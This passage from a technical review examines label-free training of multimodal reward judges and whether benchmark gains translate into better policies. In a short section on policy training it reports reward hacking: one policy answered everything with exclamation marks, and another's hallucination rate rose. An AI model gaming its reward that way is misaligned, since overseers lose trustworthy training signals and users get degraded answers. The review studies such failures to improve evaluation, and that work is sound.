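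MSRL's caption stage allows the same shortcut, because a judge that reads "yellow jacket" in a caption doesn't need to look at the photograph. Distillation partly corrects this by making the judge write the caption from the photograph, but the judge then learns to pick out only the details that GPT-5 included in its captions. If GPT-5 wrote "A kayaker paddles through rapids", the caption-trained judge would have to guess the jacket's colour, and training would reinforce its most common guess.

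The multimodal stage may not require a judge to use the images either. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues showed that the label of an image pair can often be predicted from wording alone. *MJ1* calls it "visual grounding failure" when a judge scores above chance but its scores barely change without the image. One can test for this by removing the images, as Li, Lin and colleagues did with their merged judge. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test for MSRL.

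A judge may identify a detail in an image but not use it when grading. In one of MSRL's published examples, the judge describes a photograph as showing "a historic multi-story building", then marks down an answer for calling the building historic, on the grounds that the image doesn't support this.

Park and colleagues' experiment with altered visual details suggests that text training does little for this problem. Flex-Judge made only slightly fewer errors of this kind than the Qwen model it started from, but it improved more on errors in which the judge had probably misread the image. Text training can't have improved the vision encoder, so Flex-Judge may reason more carefully about the same visual input.

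Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to use images better without changes to its vision encoder, which they kept frozen in the plot experiments. Training on ordinary image questions alone didn't improve the model's ability to find the right point on crowded plots. When plot questions made up a third of the training data, the model achieved more than 80% of the gain from training on plots alone, without losing accuracy on ordinary questions. MSRL's multimodal stage could include similar pairs. For example, the judge could compare the same two answers about the kayaker twice, once with a yellow jacket in the photograph and once with a red one, so it would have to look at the photograph to get both right.

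## Training judges without human preference labels

Developers don't need annotators to make preference pairs that require a judge to look at the image. If a program changes "yellow" to "red" in an accurate image caption, the original is better, so nobody has to compare the two. Developers can also search for right and wrong solutions to the same problem, or train a judge on its own verdicts after filtering out the unreliable ones. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that such training signals may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created.

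### Changing one fact in a caption

Training on made-up comparisons began with text. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on web pages, treating the real continuation of a passage as the better response and continuations of other passages as worse ones. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text gave steady gains on RewardBench, a text benchmark.

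*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* brings this approach to images, using altered copies of captions as the worse responses. People wrote the original captions, which come from the public PixMo collection, but nobody compared or ranked them. Most edits swap a colour, number, size or position, such as changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Others shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another image's caption. A program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

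The judge is a frozen Qwen3-VL backbone with a linear head on one of its middle layers. Its score is:

s = w · (1/T) Σ h_t

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, h_t is the hidden state of the chosen layer at token t, and w is the list of learned weights. The 2-billion-parameter version has only 2,048 of them. The Bradley–Terry loss compares each of the eight originals in a small batch with all eight altered captions. Training updates only the head, so it can't improve the backbone's perception, but it can change which of the backbone's features count towards the score.

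Having a program make the worse answer by swapping one word has an advantage over having a model write it, because the author, style and length stay the same. In one test, the team used human captions as the better responses and a model's captions of the same images as the worse ones. The resulting judge scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers.

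Edited pairs can still teach shortcuts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *DT2IT-MRM* that judges learn the patterns that separate edited responses from originals. The caption-trained heads passed one check for such shortcuts. They ranked an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but when the edit kept the caption true, the 2B head preferred the original 51% of the time and the 8B head 29%. The heads therefore weren't simply penalising edited text. Testing the heads without images would still be useful, because a swapped word can sound odd whatever the photograph shows.

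### Why another image's caption is too easy

Pairing each photograph with a caption from another photograph would be simpler than editing, but the judge could then tell the captions apart by topic alone. If the other caption describes a bowl of soup, the judge only has to notice the horses, without checking the fence.

A simplified model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* makes this precise. Suppose every caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and that 90% of captions are correct whatever the image or topic. With captions from other images as the worse responses, the score that minimises the loss is, up to a constant:

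log( how common the topic is for this image / how common it is overall )

If horses appear in 80% of the captions that fit this image and 1% of all captions, the score is log 80, or about 4.4, whether the caption calls the fence red or blue. Correctness cancels out because it is equally common in both sets of captions.

Suppose each pair contains a caption and a copy altered to reverse its correctness. If the original is correct 90% of the time, the best score difference between the correct and incorrect versions is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The judge therefore learns to prefer the correct version even though one label in ten is wrong.

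The experiments support this less clearly than the theory does. A 2B model trained only on captions from other images told its training pairs apart 99% of the time but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on altered captions. The first model scored 22.4% on the benchmark's safety column and the second scored 45.1%, which accounts for the whole gap at that column's usual weight. The column mostly measures a model's habit of preferring responses of a certain length or wording.

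The team also made pairs of images by editing the prompt ("a pizza" to "an apple") and generating both versions from the same random starting point. A judge trained on these pairs scored 56.0% on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2. A judge trained on images from unrelated prompts scored 52.7%, slightly below the 53.2% from always giving the more common label. With 1,000 test pairs, both scores have a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points.

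### How good the caption-trained judges are

The choice of layer had a large effect. At 4B, moving the head from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The best layer was four layers below the top in the 2B backbone, six below in the 4B one, and twelve below in the 8B and 32B ones. The last layers of a language model compute its next word, so they may keep less of the information a judge needs.

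The team chose the layers using that same benchmark, so labelled data did influence the judge. On VL-RewardBench, which the team did not use to choose the layers, the gain was only 2.1 points. Accuracy there rose by 7.4 points on hallucination pairs but fell by about six points on the remaining pairs.

With the 2B backbone frozen, heads trained on 15,000 pairs of edited captions also scored higher on VL-RewardBench than a head trained on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs. The edited-caption heads scored 67.9% to 70.9%, depending on the mix of edits, and the RLAIF-V head scored 66.0%. The captions are longer than RLAIF-V's answers, so the edited-caption heads were trained on more than twice as many tokens. When the team trained the backbone as well, the RLAIF-V score rose to 73.5%, although some RLAIF-V pairs overlap with the benchmark. Edited captions therefore suit a frozen backbone, but they may not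 be better training data in general.

The 32B judge scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, against 65.8% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. *DT2IT-MRM* reports 70.2% for GPT-5.2, which is about a year old and beats the 32B judge on the macro average, 67.0% to 64.9%. The best trained judge in the *DT2IT-MRM* comparison, an 8B scalar model, reached 83.5%.

Comparing the head with its own backbone, prompted as a judge, tests the method more directly. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the frozen 32B backbone scored 64.6% as a generative judge and 59.9% with the caption-trained head, so the backbone evidently has judging ability that the head doesn't use. But the head needs only one pass per response and writes no text, while the generative judge writes a judgement for each order of the two answers.

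Labels from a strong AI model can improve a judge further without human comparisons. For part of its training data, *DT2IT-MRM* had one model write several answers to each question. It then had GPT-5.2 score them against a reference answer, first side by side and then separately, and kept only the pairs that both methods ranked the same way. An 8B judge trained on 337,000 of these pairs scored 77.7% on VL-RewardBench and 78.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 72.4% and 73.3% for the 32B caption-trained judge. This approach needs reference answers and a labelling model strong enough to use them.

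### Searching for right and wrong reasoning

Judge-MCTS, which Chen and colleagues propose alongside M-JudgeBench, gets realistic mistakes in long calculations by having a model solve the same problem in many ways. Changing a colour in a caption can't produce such mistakes. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and explores the promising branches more.

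If a chart shows sales rising from 40 to 50, one path might correctly calculate the increase as 25%, while another divides by 50 instead of 40 and gets 20%. Both look reasonable, and the second contains a mistake the model actually makes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the steps, and a stronger model, Seed1.6-VL, guided the selection of paths.

Chen and colleagues sorted the finished solutions by length and correctness, then paired both short and long correct solutions with both short and long wrong ones. The correct solution in a pair can therefore be the shorter or the longer one, which keeps the judge from relying on length.

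The search produced 13,000 pairs. The team added them to about 142,000 pairs from existing preference datasets, so the finished judges were still trained on preference labels. In a second version, the team trained the judge on the existing pairs alone, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of both. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench without safety | M-JudgeBench |
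|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 80.1 | 44.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.8 | 62.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Existing pairs only | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| Existing and search pairs, supervised | 76.8 | 65.7 | 57.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with search pairs | 80.8 | 65.5 | 62.4 |

The final judge beats R1-Reward by 8.8 points on VL-RewardBench and 17.9 on M-JudgeBench. It beats UnifiedReward-Think by 6.9 and 15.5 points on the same two benchmarks. Part of the lead on M-JudgeBench comes from the newer backbone, which outscored both judges before any training.

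Adding the search pairs to supervised training made little difference outside M-JudgeBench, changing the other two scores by less than half a point. Reinforcement learning raised the VL-RewardBench score by 3.6 points over the judge trained on existing pairs. The search data may not have caused this gain, because no reinforcement learning run used existing pairs alone.

Even on M-JudgeBench, most of the gain comes from pairs in which a correct answer with no explanation is paired with a detailed wrong solution. The judge trained on existing data got 4.3% of these right and the final judge got 35.6%, which is still worse than guessing. Excluding these pairs, the two judges score about 71% and 72%.

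The search pairs did help to undo a bias toward shorter solutions, which the 8B judge had learned from the existing pairs. The untrained model chose the correct solution 65% of the time when it was the shorter one and 52% when it was the longer one. Training on existing pairs changed these figures to 90% and 27%, and later reinforcement learning with search pairs mostly reversed the change, bringing them to 73% and 51%.

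R1-Reward's 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, which appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that their judge leads on all three benchmarks, matches R1-Reward's original results. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the original evaluation always showed the better answer first. In *DT2IT-MRM*'s own run, the released model scored 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and 50.8% on VL-RewardBench. These scores may be too low, because the model often repeated itself until no verdict could be extracted. Still, they cast doubt on the earlier evidence for reasoning judges that relied on R1-Reward, including its 30-point lead over a scalar model at coding. UnifiedReward-Think's score on VL-RewardBench was nearly the same in both evaluations, at 73.0% in the new run and 73.8% in the original.

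### Learning from the judge's own verdicts

A judge can also make its own pairs and learn from its own reasoning about them. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B this way in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, using about 100,000 image questions and no stronger model.

For captions and other long answers, the model writes a response and then a version with a few details changed. In one example, a "bustling downtown area with modern skyscrapers" becomes a "quiet suburban area with colonial buildings". For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer is treated as the better response, and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse one.

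The model then judges each pair in both orders and explains its choices. Lin and colleagues keep the explanations only if the verdict matches the expected one both times. A judge that always picks the first answer never passes this filter, although one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time. The model trains on the remaining explanations, and the improved judge starts the next round. The share of data that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

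| Llama-3.2-11B | VL-RewardBench macro | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 49.9 |
| Round 1 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 51.9 |
| Round 2 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| Round 3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| Round 4 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

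The judge's score on VL-RewardBench rises 15.5 points to 53.8%, although the abstract gives the final score as 51%. The finished judge slightly beats GPT-4o on general requests but is far behind it on both averages. Its scores on general requests and hallucination are close to chance. The untrained model did much worse than chance on these pairs, so it must have had a systematic preference for the wrong answers. The training loop may have removed that preference without teaching the judge much about spotting errors.

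On Multimodal RewardBench, the average rose by only four points. Most of the gain came from short questions about images, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. Safety accuracy barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of deliberately biased or toxic answers in the training pairs. They also stopped training when benchmark scores levelled off, so labelled data again had some influence.

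The judge's explanations improved over the rounds of training. In one pair, one caption describes a bus as red and the other describes it as blue. After the first round, the judge called both captions accurate and chose the one with the red bus for its detail. After the third, it chose the same caption because the bus is red. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, explanations from later rounds were better in 55% of cases and those from early rounds in 10%.

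### Errors the judge shares with its training signal

Self-training works best on mistakes that the model makes only some of the time. Suppose a kayaker's jacket is yellow, and the model says "yellow" 70% of the time and "red" otherwise. If it answers 16 times, "yellow" wins a majority about 93% of the time, and training on the majority answer makes the model a more reliable judge. If the model says "yellow" only 30% of the time, "red" wins just as often, and training strengthens the mistake.

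The filter on verdicts doesn't catch this. Suppose the model describes a yellow jacket as red, then changes "red" to "yellow" to make the worse caption. The true caption is labeled worse. A judge with the same misperception prefers "red" in both orders, so its explanation passes the filter. If the judge sees the jacket correctly, the filter discards its explanation.

Longer reasoning may make agreement among a model's answers a less reliable sign of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested models with reasoning on and off, using five benchmarks and about 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after statistical correction.

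One of Lin and colleagues' results seems to go against this worry. Pairs based on the majority answer trained a better judge than pairs based on the known correct answer, by 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on short image questions. This was partly because more of the majority pairs passed the filter, and the advantage shrank when both sets were the same size. A judge can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. In one example, the judge rejected a response that had miscopied a number, but its reason was that the other response was more detailed.

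Wrong labels also do less damage if they don't all push the judge in the same direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a batch have a shared component in majority-vote training. Scattered mistakes about colours, counts and positions should partly cancel out, but a consistent confusion of yellow with red would not. Wang and colleagues say in the MSRL paper that rewards based on a model's confidence or self-checking often spread errors and soon stop helping.

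A judge can also clean up existing labels. *DT2IT-MRM* keeps a pair if its current judge agrees with the label and otherwise has several other models vote on it. Adding five public datasets without this cleaning lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 79.3% to 74.2%. With cleaning, accuracy stayed at 79.3% on that benchmark and rose from 79.1% to 83.5% on VL-RewardBench. But if the judge agrees with a wrong label, the pair is kept without a vote.

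Correcting a shared error requires training information that doesn't come from the judge, such as human captions. If PixMo's caption says the jacket is yellow, the altered copy is still the wrong one even if the backbone usually identifies the jacket as red. The head can then learn to use any trace of the right colour in the backbone's hidden states, but it can't recover a difference those states don't contain. An outside checker, such as an object detector, can provide similar information about the policy's own answers, which *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used to retrain its head.

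## Whether higher benchmark scores produce better models

Benchmark accuracy only indirectly measures a judge's effect on the policy, which is what matters. Two more direct tests are whether the judge can pick good answers from the policy's samples (Best-of-N) and whether the policy improves when trained on the judge's scores. In several experiments, judges with higher benchmark scores also did better on these tests, but other experiments showed no link or even a reverse one.

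### Picking the best of several answers

VL-RewardBench had generative judges choose among sampled answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems with images. Across judges, benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. The benchmark's main evaluation covered 16 models with macro averages from 33.9% to 62.5%, so judges vary widely in ability. Some of this correlation comes from shared questions, because many of the benchmark's reasoning pairs use MMMU-Pro questions and a judge that can solve them has an advantage on both tests.

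Hu and colleagues ran a broader test for Multimodal RewardBench 2, using one outside benchmark for each of its four tasks. For every benchmark, a weaker and a stronger model each generated eight responses per prompt, and seven judges picked winners through knockout tournaments. The correlation between a judge's score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was above 0.8 for every task and model. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the image generator FLUX's score from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images. To limit overlap, the team removed any Multimodal RewardBench 2 pairs taken from an outside benchmark before comparing scores on that benchmark. They also excluded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because these models often grade such benchmarks.

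With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. Eight high correlations are more convincing than one, but they all come from the same seven judges.

Both tests used general models that differ greatly in size and training. A model with better vision and reasoning should do better both on a benchmark and at choosing answers. The results show that large differences in competence affect both, but they don't show that adding three points to a judge's score with a new training recipe will help a policy.

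### Training a policy with different rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward by using it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. The prompts covered fine visual details, charts and reasoning, and the policy generated eight answers to each. Every prompt had a known answer, so the team could also try a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The table shows five of the nine published scores and the average of all nine.

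| Reward | WildVision | LLaVA-Wild | MathVista | MMBench | Hallucination test | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 | 43.1 | 58.3 |
| Exact match | 46.4 | 80.3 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 84.0 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 45.4 | 60.0 |
| BaseReward and exact match | 54.0 | 85.0 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

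Using exact matching as the reward improved the policy's mathematics but made it worse at conversation, which WildVision and LLaVA-Wild test. BaseReward improved conversation but made mathematics worse, although the MathVista score fell by less than one point. Combining the two rewards kept both gains.

The combined reward gives 1 to an answer that matches the known answer and σ(r) to any other, where r is BaseReward's score. If the known answer is "Yellow", then "The kayaker wears a yellow jacket" fails the match but still gets 0.77 if BaseReward scores it 1.2, while "Red" gets 0.18 if BaseReward scores it −1.5. BaseReward also helps on hard prompts where all eight answers fail the match, because exact matching alone would score them equally and give GRPO no training signal. One weakness is that a wrong answer that BaseReward scores at 3 gets 0.95, almost as much as the right one.

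R1-Reward has a much higher published score than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench, but the policy trained with R1-Reward did worse than the one trained with BaseReward on seven of nine scores. Zhang and colleagues write that BaseReward was better on every benchmark, but in their own results R1-Reward was ahead by 0.1 points on MMBench and 0.3 on MathVista, which are margins too small to matter.

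BaseReward leads R1-Reward by about ten points on VL-RewardBench, so that benchmark, unlike Multimodal RewardBench, predicted the better judge. But the two benchmarks may not really conflict, because *DT2IT-MRM* raised doubts about R1-Reward's published score. In any case, comparing two judges with one training run each can't establish which benchmark predicts better.

In Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues compared three judges by using each to build preference pairs for the same vision-language reasoning model. They trained the model on these pairs with mixed preference optimization, which combines several preference signals. Its MathVista score rose from 69.2% to 71.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, 71.8% with InternVL3-8B and 73.5% with Skywork-VL Reward. The judges ranked in the same order on VL-RewardBench, where they scored 48.0%, 57.0% and 73.1%.

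The gains vary much less than the benchmark scores. An extra 25 points on VL-RewardBench corresponded to only 2.3 more on MathVista. Even a judge that scored below chance on VL-RewardBench improved the policy, though this is less surprising given how hard the benchmark's pairs are.

Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, using the judge that scores all candidate answers together. The policy's WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% and its LLaVA-Bench score from 92.4 to 97.0, while its results on 24 standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The best policy trained with a judge that scored each answer separately reached 55.8% on WildVision and 91.6 on LLaVA-Bench. This is consistent with the joint judge's higher benchmark accuracy when both judges use the same backbone.

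The policies trained with the two judges used different settings, though. The policy trained with joint scoring used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a KL penalty of 0.05. Of the four runs with separate scoring, three used half that learning rate and a weaker penalty of 0.02, and the fourth used a tenth of the learning rate and a much stronger penalty of 0.5. Two of the runs with the weak penalty ended in reward hacking. One policy answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, so the judge may not have been the cause. Training with both judges under the same settings would show whether it was.

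GPT-4 graded the open-ended benchmarks in this test, so some of the improvement could be extra text, which automated graders tend to favour.

### Higher scores without better choices

Training Molmo2-4B as a judge raised its macro average on VL-RewardBench from 59.6% to 82.2%. But in Yang and colleagues' best-of-four test, its accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.5% on images, and more on video questions, from 43.2% to 50.7%.

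The training data probably explains much of the difference between the two image results. It included samples from four of the five preference datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs, so the judge had been trained on the kinds of answers in that benchmark, though perhaps not on the pairs themselves. The best-of-four test, however, used new questions and answers from other models.

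*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives the clearest case of judges that tie on a benchmark but behave differently. The team trained two linear heads on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone to prefer captions over edited copies. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to measure how far each edit lowered that score. One head learned from the 15,000 pairs with the largest drops, and the other from 15,000 pairs with almost no drop.

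The first head scored 59.7% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the second scored 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the second head also did better, with 78.4% to the first's 72.0%. On its reasoning pairs, the first head did better, with 63.4% to 56.8%. The hallucination gap of 6.4 points is nearly three times its standard error, so it's probably real. The reasoning gap is about the same size but comes from only 317 pairs, so it could be due to chance.

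A head's weights depend directly on its training pairs. In a simplified version of the training, the best weights satisfy:

w = (β/λ) · average of σ(−β w · d) d

Here d is the difference between the backbone's hidden states for the better and worse captions, β is a scaling constant, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The factor σ(−β w · d) is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, and a pair counts more when this probability is higher. The average depends on which edits are used.

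A benchmark counts only how many pairs the head ranks correctly. If half the pairs test object recognition and half test calculation, a head that gets 80% of the recognition pairs and 60% of the calculation pairs right has the same total as one with those percentages reversed. The equation doesn't exactly describe the real heads, because the team trained them with a different optimiser, but it explains how there can be a real difference between heads with the same total accuracy.

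It is less certain what the heads learned from the two sets of edits. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and in 43% of pairs the edit came after that point. The pairs with no drop came from this group, so the heads may differ because one learned from early edits and the other from late ones, rather than because of how easy the edits were to see. The hallucination gap was smaller, at 4.4 points, at 4 billion parameters with 5,000 training pairs per head.

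### How the pool of answers changes the result

The same work tested its judges with Best-of-N, using 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-VL models of two sizes. One set of prompts was 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct answer.

| Method of choosing | 2B model's answers | 8B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
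| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Probabilities from an untrained 2B model | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B caption-trained head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B caption-trained head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B head was the better judge for the 2B model's answers, and the 2B head was better for the 8B model's, so the ranking of the two heads depended on which model wrote the answers.

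The 8B policy often repeated its mistakes. Its most common answer made up 85% of the samples on average and was wrong on 32% of the questions. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share, but a judge can, and the 2B head beat voting by 10.8 points. But an untrained model's probabilities did almost as well, so training the head may have added nothing. On the standard tests MathVista and MMMU, where agreement among answers is a better sign of correctness, majority voting beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

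Captions were harder for the heads. They were scored with CHAIR, which here is the share of captions that mention an object missing from the photograph. Averaged over two sets of photographs and both policies, CHAIR was 37.1% for the policy's default caption, 39.1% for a random sample and 39.7% for the sample chosen by the 8B head. Always choosing the best caption in each pool would have lowered it to 7.7%, so the head missed many better captions.

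The heads almost always prefer a caption to a copy with one planted error, but the error lowers the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scores within a pool. If an error lowered the score by half a standard deviation and other differences between captions moved it at random, a faulty caption would outscore a clean one about 36% of the time. With 16 captions that differ in content and wording, those other differences can easily determine which one scores highest.

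### Training a judge on the policy's own mistakes

The team then retrained the 2B head on answers sampled from the policies themselves. Automatic checks labeled each answer right or wrong, using CHAIR for captions and the known answers for questions. Each of the 3,462 training pairs combined a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, and about 70% of the pairs came from MathVista and MMMU.

The retrained head chose captions with a hallucination rate of 32.1%, 5.1 points below that of the policy's default captions (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). Some of its training pairs came from the same pools as the test, so the fairer estimate comes from a version trained without captions from one of the two photo sets. That version still cut hallucination on the excluded set by 4.1 points.

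The head's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.9% to 68.8% on the hallucination pairs, yet it was better at preventing hallucinations in the policy's captions.

The benefit may be narrower than it appears, because CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measure, and it checks only whether a caption mentions certain objects that aren't in the image. A caption can score well while getting a colour wrong, or by mentioning very little. The experiment would be stronger with a second measure of accuracy and a check on how much the chosen captions describe.

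Benchmark accuracy doesn't always fall, either. The 4B head's VL-RewardBench score rose from 68.0% to 69.0% after it was retrained on 2,400 checked pairs, starting from its caption-trained weights. A 4B head trained on the same pairs from scratch scored 61.6%. The pairs may have been too few to change the first head much, and the published results don't show whether it became better at choosing captions.

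The same approach worked for generated pictures. Qwen-Image generated 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked the objects and their number, colours and positions. A randomly chosen picture passed 76.5% of the time, and a perfect choice would have passed 95.6% of the time. The 2B head trained only on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random choice. Heads trained on pictures from edited prompts did 2.5 points better than random, and CLIP did 3.0 points better. An 8B head trained on 3,000 pairs of pictures that the detector had checked did 5.4 points better, although the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3. Here too, the detector supplied both that head's training labels and the final test.

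Better selection has not yet produced a better policy in these experiments. The team used DPO to train the 2B policy on pairs of its own answers that were chosen by the 8B caption-trained head, labelled by the automatic checks, or picked at random. The share of captions that mention an object missing from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with the head's pairs, 41.4% with the checked pairs and 41.2% with the random pairs. Random pairs therefore gave most of the improvement without any judge. The head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to mention a missing object. As a share of all objects mentioned, errors fell most with the checked pairs, from 8.3% to 7.3%.

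The result with random pairs matters for the other training experiments too. Wang and colleagues compared policies trained with three judges against an untrained policy, but did not train one on random pairs. Some of the two-point gain with their weakest judge could therefore come from the training method rather than the judge's choices.

### How both findings can hold

The high correlations and the contrary results come from different kinds of judges. General models prompted as judges differ in how well they see, reason and recall facts, and these abilities help them judge almost any set of answers. The heads in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* sit on frozen backbones, so two heads on the same backbone have the same perception and differ only in which features they reward. For such judges, a higher benchmark score may just mean that the training pairs resembled the pairs in the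 benchmark.

The correlation between benchmark score and usefulness also depends on how much the judges differ in quality. Suppose a judge's usefulness to a policy equals its benchmark score plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the judges' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 10/√(10² + 4²) = 0.93. If the scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation is 1/√(1² + 4²) = 0.24. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still provide little evidence about which of two similar recipes is better.

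The published scores from Yang and colleagues show the same effect. Across the eleven general models they prompted as judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlates at 0.70 with accuracy at picking the best of four image answers. The correlation falls to about zero without the three commercial models, which lead on the best-of-four test. That test has only 240 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about six points either way, and most of the open models' scores are closer together than that. GPT-5 and Claude also wrote some of the answers they judged, which may have inflated the 0.70 correlation.

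The source of the answers also matters, because answers from a single policy share the mistakes it tends to make, unlike those in many benchmark pairs. In Hu and colleagues' tests on generated pictures, general judges were less accurate when both pictures came from the same model, but the strongest judges remained the strongest. A specialised judge has less general ability to rely on when the mistakes differ from those in its training data, which would explain why training on the policy's own answers helped.

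### A sound test of a new recipe

A developer who changes one part of a recipe should compare the new judge with one built from the same backbone, preference pairs and amount of training. Both versions need several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can't show whether a two-point gain would recur. If the new recipe adds data, as learning from text does, the comparison judge should get an equal amount of ordinary data.

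The test pairs must not overlap with the training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* checks for overlap by reducing each image to a 256-bit fingerprint and flagging training and test images whose fingerprints differ by ten bits or fewer, along with identical prompts. Dropping the flagged pairs can reverse a result, as it did for the judge fine-tuned on RLAIF-V. The developer should also choose layers, learning rates and stopping points on a separate set, and use the final test only once.

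A test of a judge that reads two answers together should show it each pair in both orders and count the two verdicts separately. The test should also use the same selection method that the judge will use later. In Yang and colleagues' tests, R1-Reward picked the best of four image answers 58.8% of the time when it compared every pair, but only 40.0% of the time when it saw all four at once. Qwen3-VL-32B did better when it saw all four at once, at 67.5% against 60.8% for comparing pairs.

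The next measurement is on-policy accuracy. The policy writes several answers to each of a few hundred new prompts, and people or a reliable checker label pairs of them. If two judges disagree on 20% of the pairs, the developer needs about 900 pairs to detect a three-point difference in accuracy. The developer can measure reward variance on the same answers without more labels, after putting both judges' scores on a common scale. It also helps to compare how far a factual error lowers a score with the usual spread of scores within a group of answers, since this ratio helped explain why the caption-trained heads chose poorly.

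The same answers can also be used to test Best-of-N selection. The judge has to beat a random choice, the policy's default answer, the shortest answer, a majority vote where answers can match, and the untrained backbone used as a judge. Always choosing the best answer gives the upper limit. With 500 prompts and 16 answers each, a scalar judge needs 8,000 passes, and a generative judge needs 15,000 judgements to run knockout tournaments with each pair judged in both orders.

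A full training run is still necessary, because none of these measures shows how the policy will change once it starts to exploit the judge. The developer should use each judge to train the same policy on the same prompts, with an equal search over learning rates and KL penalties. Runs with random preference pairs, or with exact matching where answers are known, show how much of the gain is possible without a judge. The developer should measure quality at several points during training, since a judge that helps for 100 steps may do harm by step 500. The final grades should come from people, or at least from a model unrelated to the judge. The results should include answer length so readers can see whether the policy simply learned to write more.
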